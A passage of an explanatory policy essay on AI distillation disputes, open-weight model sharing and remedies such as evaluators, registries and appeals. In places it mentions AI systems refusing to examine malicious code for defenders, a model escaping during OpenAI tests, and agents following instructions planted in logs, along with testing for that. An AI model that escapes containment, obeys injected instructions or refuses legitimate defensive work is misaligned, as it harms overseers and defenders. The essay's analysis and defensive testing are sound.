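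The American developers had made the accusation first. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The White House repeated the general charge in April.

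China rejects the White House's claim that it is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Its embassy in Washington called this "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Reuters reported in November that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own large models. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) describes it as legitimate and widely used. The US complaint is about using fraudulent accounts and copying a competitor's model without permission.

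The attribution tests described earlier give the accusation some independent support. Leading models mistook most of GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, which is what distillation would produce. This isn't proof, and it doesn't show how much copying helped the Chinese models. Reuters' sources disagreed about that. One American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

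Ng believes that much of the talk about AI safety is now an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to hold back competitors. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, drew a related lesson from the Hugging Face case, that American companies only make themselves less competitive by limiting tasks that Chinese models handle. Companies may well want to hold back competitors, but a complaint made for selfish reasons can still be true. Supporters of open models have interests too. Hugging Face's business depends on these models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was among their most vocal advocates after the attack.

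Even if all the distillation charges are true, they concern how companies made their models, not whether the models are safe for a hospital to use. The model that did the forensic work for Hugging Face came from Z.ai, one of the six accused companies. A rule barring distilled models from approved use would have excluded it regardless of how well it could do the job.

Separate security arguments against Chinese models do bear on safety. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This weakness would matter a great deal in a model that reads attack logs, because the attacker wrote part of their contents. Buyers can also test each model for it without relying on the developer's nationality.

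### How freely to share capable models

These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether defenders are better off when powerful AI is widely available. De Gregorio's account of lost control is a reason for caution, though he wants restrictions on openness to be the exception.

Delangue takes the opposite view. In a statement that OpenAI published with its own account of the incident, he said no company could make AI safe by working alone and in secret, and he called for "broad access to AI for every defender". He told Forlini that during an attack, defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out a more general version of this position in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that help defence more than attack, and prefers ones that don't concentrate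 power in a central authority.

AgentSnare's small decoy model easily meets Buterin's condition that the technology should help defence more than attack, because an attacker gains little from a model that invents fake files. A software repair mostly meets it once people have installed the update. A general model with hacking skill may not. GLM-5.2 helped a victim, but its successor wrote the Firefox attacks described earlier. Sharing such a model helps defenders on balance if they can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, which one well-handled incident can't establish.

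Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely downloadable. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give sensitive records only to approved users. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without them.

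The paper's best argument for common standards is an inconsistency from 2025. Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping with biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, as the paper acknowledges, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But there was no shared test to settle the question, and one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model.

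Vetted downloads become riskier as more organisations receive them. Suppose a developer sends the weights to 20 laboratories, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking them or having them stolen. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 percent. With 500 laboratories, it is over 99 percent. A leaked medical database seriously harms the people in it, but a leaked model becomes available to everyone as an open-weight model. Sandboxes avoid this risk, though they would not have suited Hugging Face, which wanted to keep its data on its own machines.

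### What market figures can show

No market data isolates the effect of policing on competition. The available figures mostly show that open models have continued to do well. Özcan and colleagues report that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The Stack reported in July 2026 that developers preferred Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in a blind test of web-design code, and that leading Chinese models were notably cheaper than American ones.

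This is some evidence against the idea that established American companies have already locked out their rivals. It doesn't show what effect sanctioning schemes have, because most of them are new and many other things affect a model's popularity. Open models might have grown faster without the schemes, or the schemes might have made no difference.

Any disadvantage to small firms would be easiest to measure with agent registries. If some websites began to admit only listed agents and similar websites did not, a researcher could compare how much traffic small operators' agents lost on each group. If their traffic fell by 40 percent on the restrictive sites and 10 percent on the others, the rule would probably account for about 30 percentage points of the drop. Cloudflare has much of the necessary data. Developers that control access to defensive models could publish how many applicants of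 each size they accept and how long those applicants wait.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies address different problems, and several would work badly alone.

| Remedy | What it would help with | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Developers and governments that approve or condemn models on private evidence | Evaluators need access, and somebody has to pay them |
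| Public detectors | Accused people who can't repeat a test | Forgers and evaders can practise against them |
| Open standards | Dependence on one company's technology | Most sites may still use one company's list |
| Published error rates | Schemes that wrongly exclude small operators | Wrong refusals that nobody investigates |
| Appeals | Individual mistakes | Emergencies that end before the appeal does |
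| Vetted models that defenders run themselves | Refusals and sudden loss of access | Hardware costs, and attackers can have the same model |

Outside evaluation is most valuable where the only account comes from an interested party. OpenAI says its own security team noticed the unusual activity. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that employees first saw signs of the escape on the weekend after Hugging Face had gone public. Both accounts may be true, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether OpenAI can contain its own tests. OpenAI engaged two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved, and said they would publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. A standing arrangement would be better than one a company sets up after an accident. Bengio's nonprofit laboratories would go further by moving defensive research itself out of companies.

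The EU Code's compromise on text watermarks is to make a free detector available only to experts. This makes sense as long as an accused person can ask one of those experts to repeat the test. Open standards are a similarly sensible approach for registries, as long as websites can switch lists without switching security providers.

Error rates should cover refusals as well as detections. Suppose a registry refuses 100 agents, 20 appeal and 10 win. The number of wrongful refusals could be anything from 10 to 90, because nobody has reviewed the 80 that didn't appeal. Small operators are the least likely to have time to appeal, so counting only appeals would undercount the harm to them. An outside auditor would produce a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the refusals. Reporting the results by size of operator would give direct evidence of any bias towards large firms.

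Appeals are useful when the decision will still matter by the time the appeal is settled. A start-up that Cloudflare leaves off its list can wait a week for an answer if sites only slow its agent down in the meantime. But the attack on Hugging Face was over in four days, so a defender in that position needs approval in advance or a model that doesn't require approval.

The strength of Hugging Face's own advice is that a model on the defender's machines remains available even if a government or a developer changes its mind. To vet the model beyond checking the file's name, the defender could give it the log of an old attack that the staff already understand and count what it misses or invents, then plant instructions in the log and see whether it obeys them. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would later confirm that the staff are running the copy they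 tested. The model can read logs without an internet connection.

Cost is the main obstacle for small organisations. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a company with modest hardware could manage with a much smaller model. Another replied that four desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2, but neither offered test results. An industry association or public agency could vet a few models of different sizes on everyone's behalf, publish how well each one reads attack logs, and keep a shared machine ready for members that can't afford their own.
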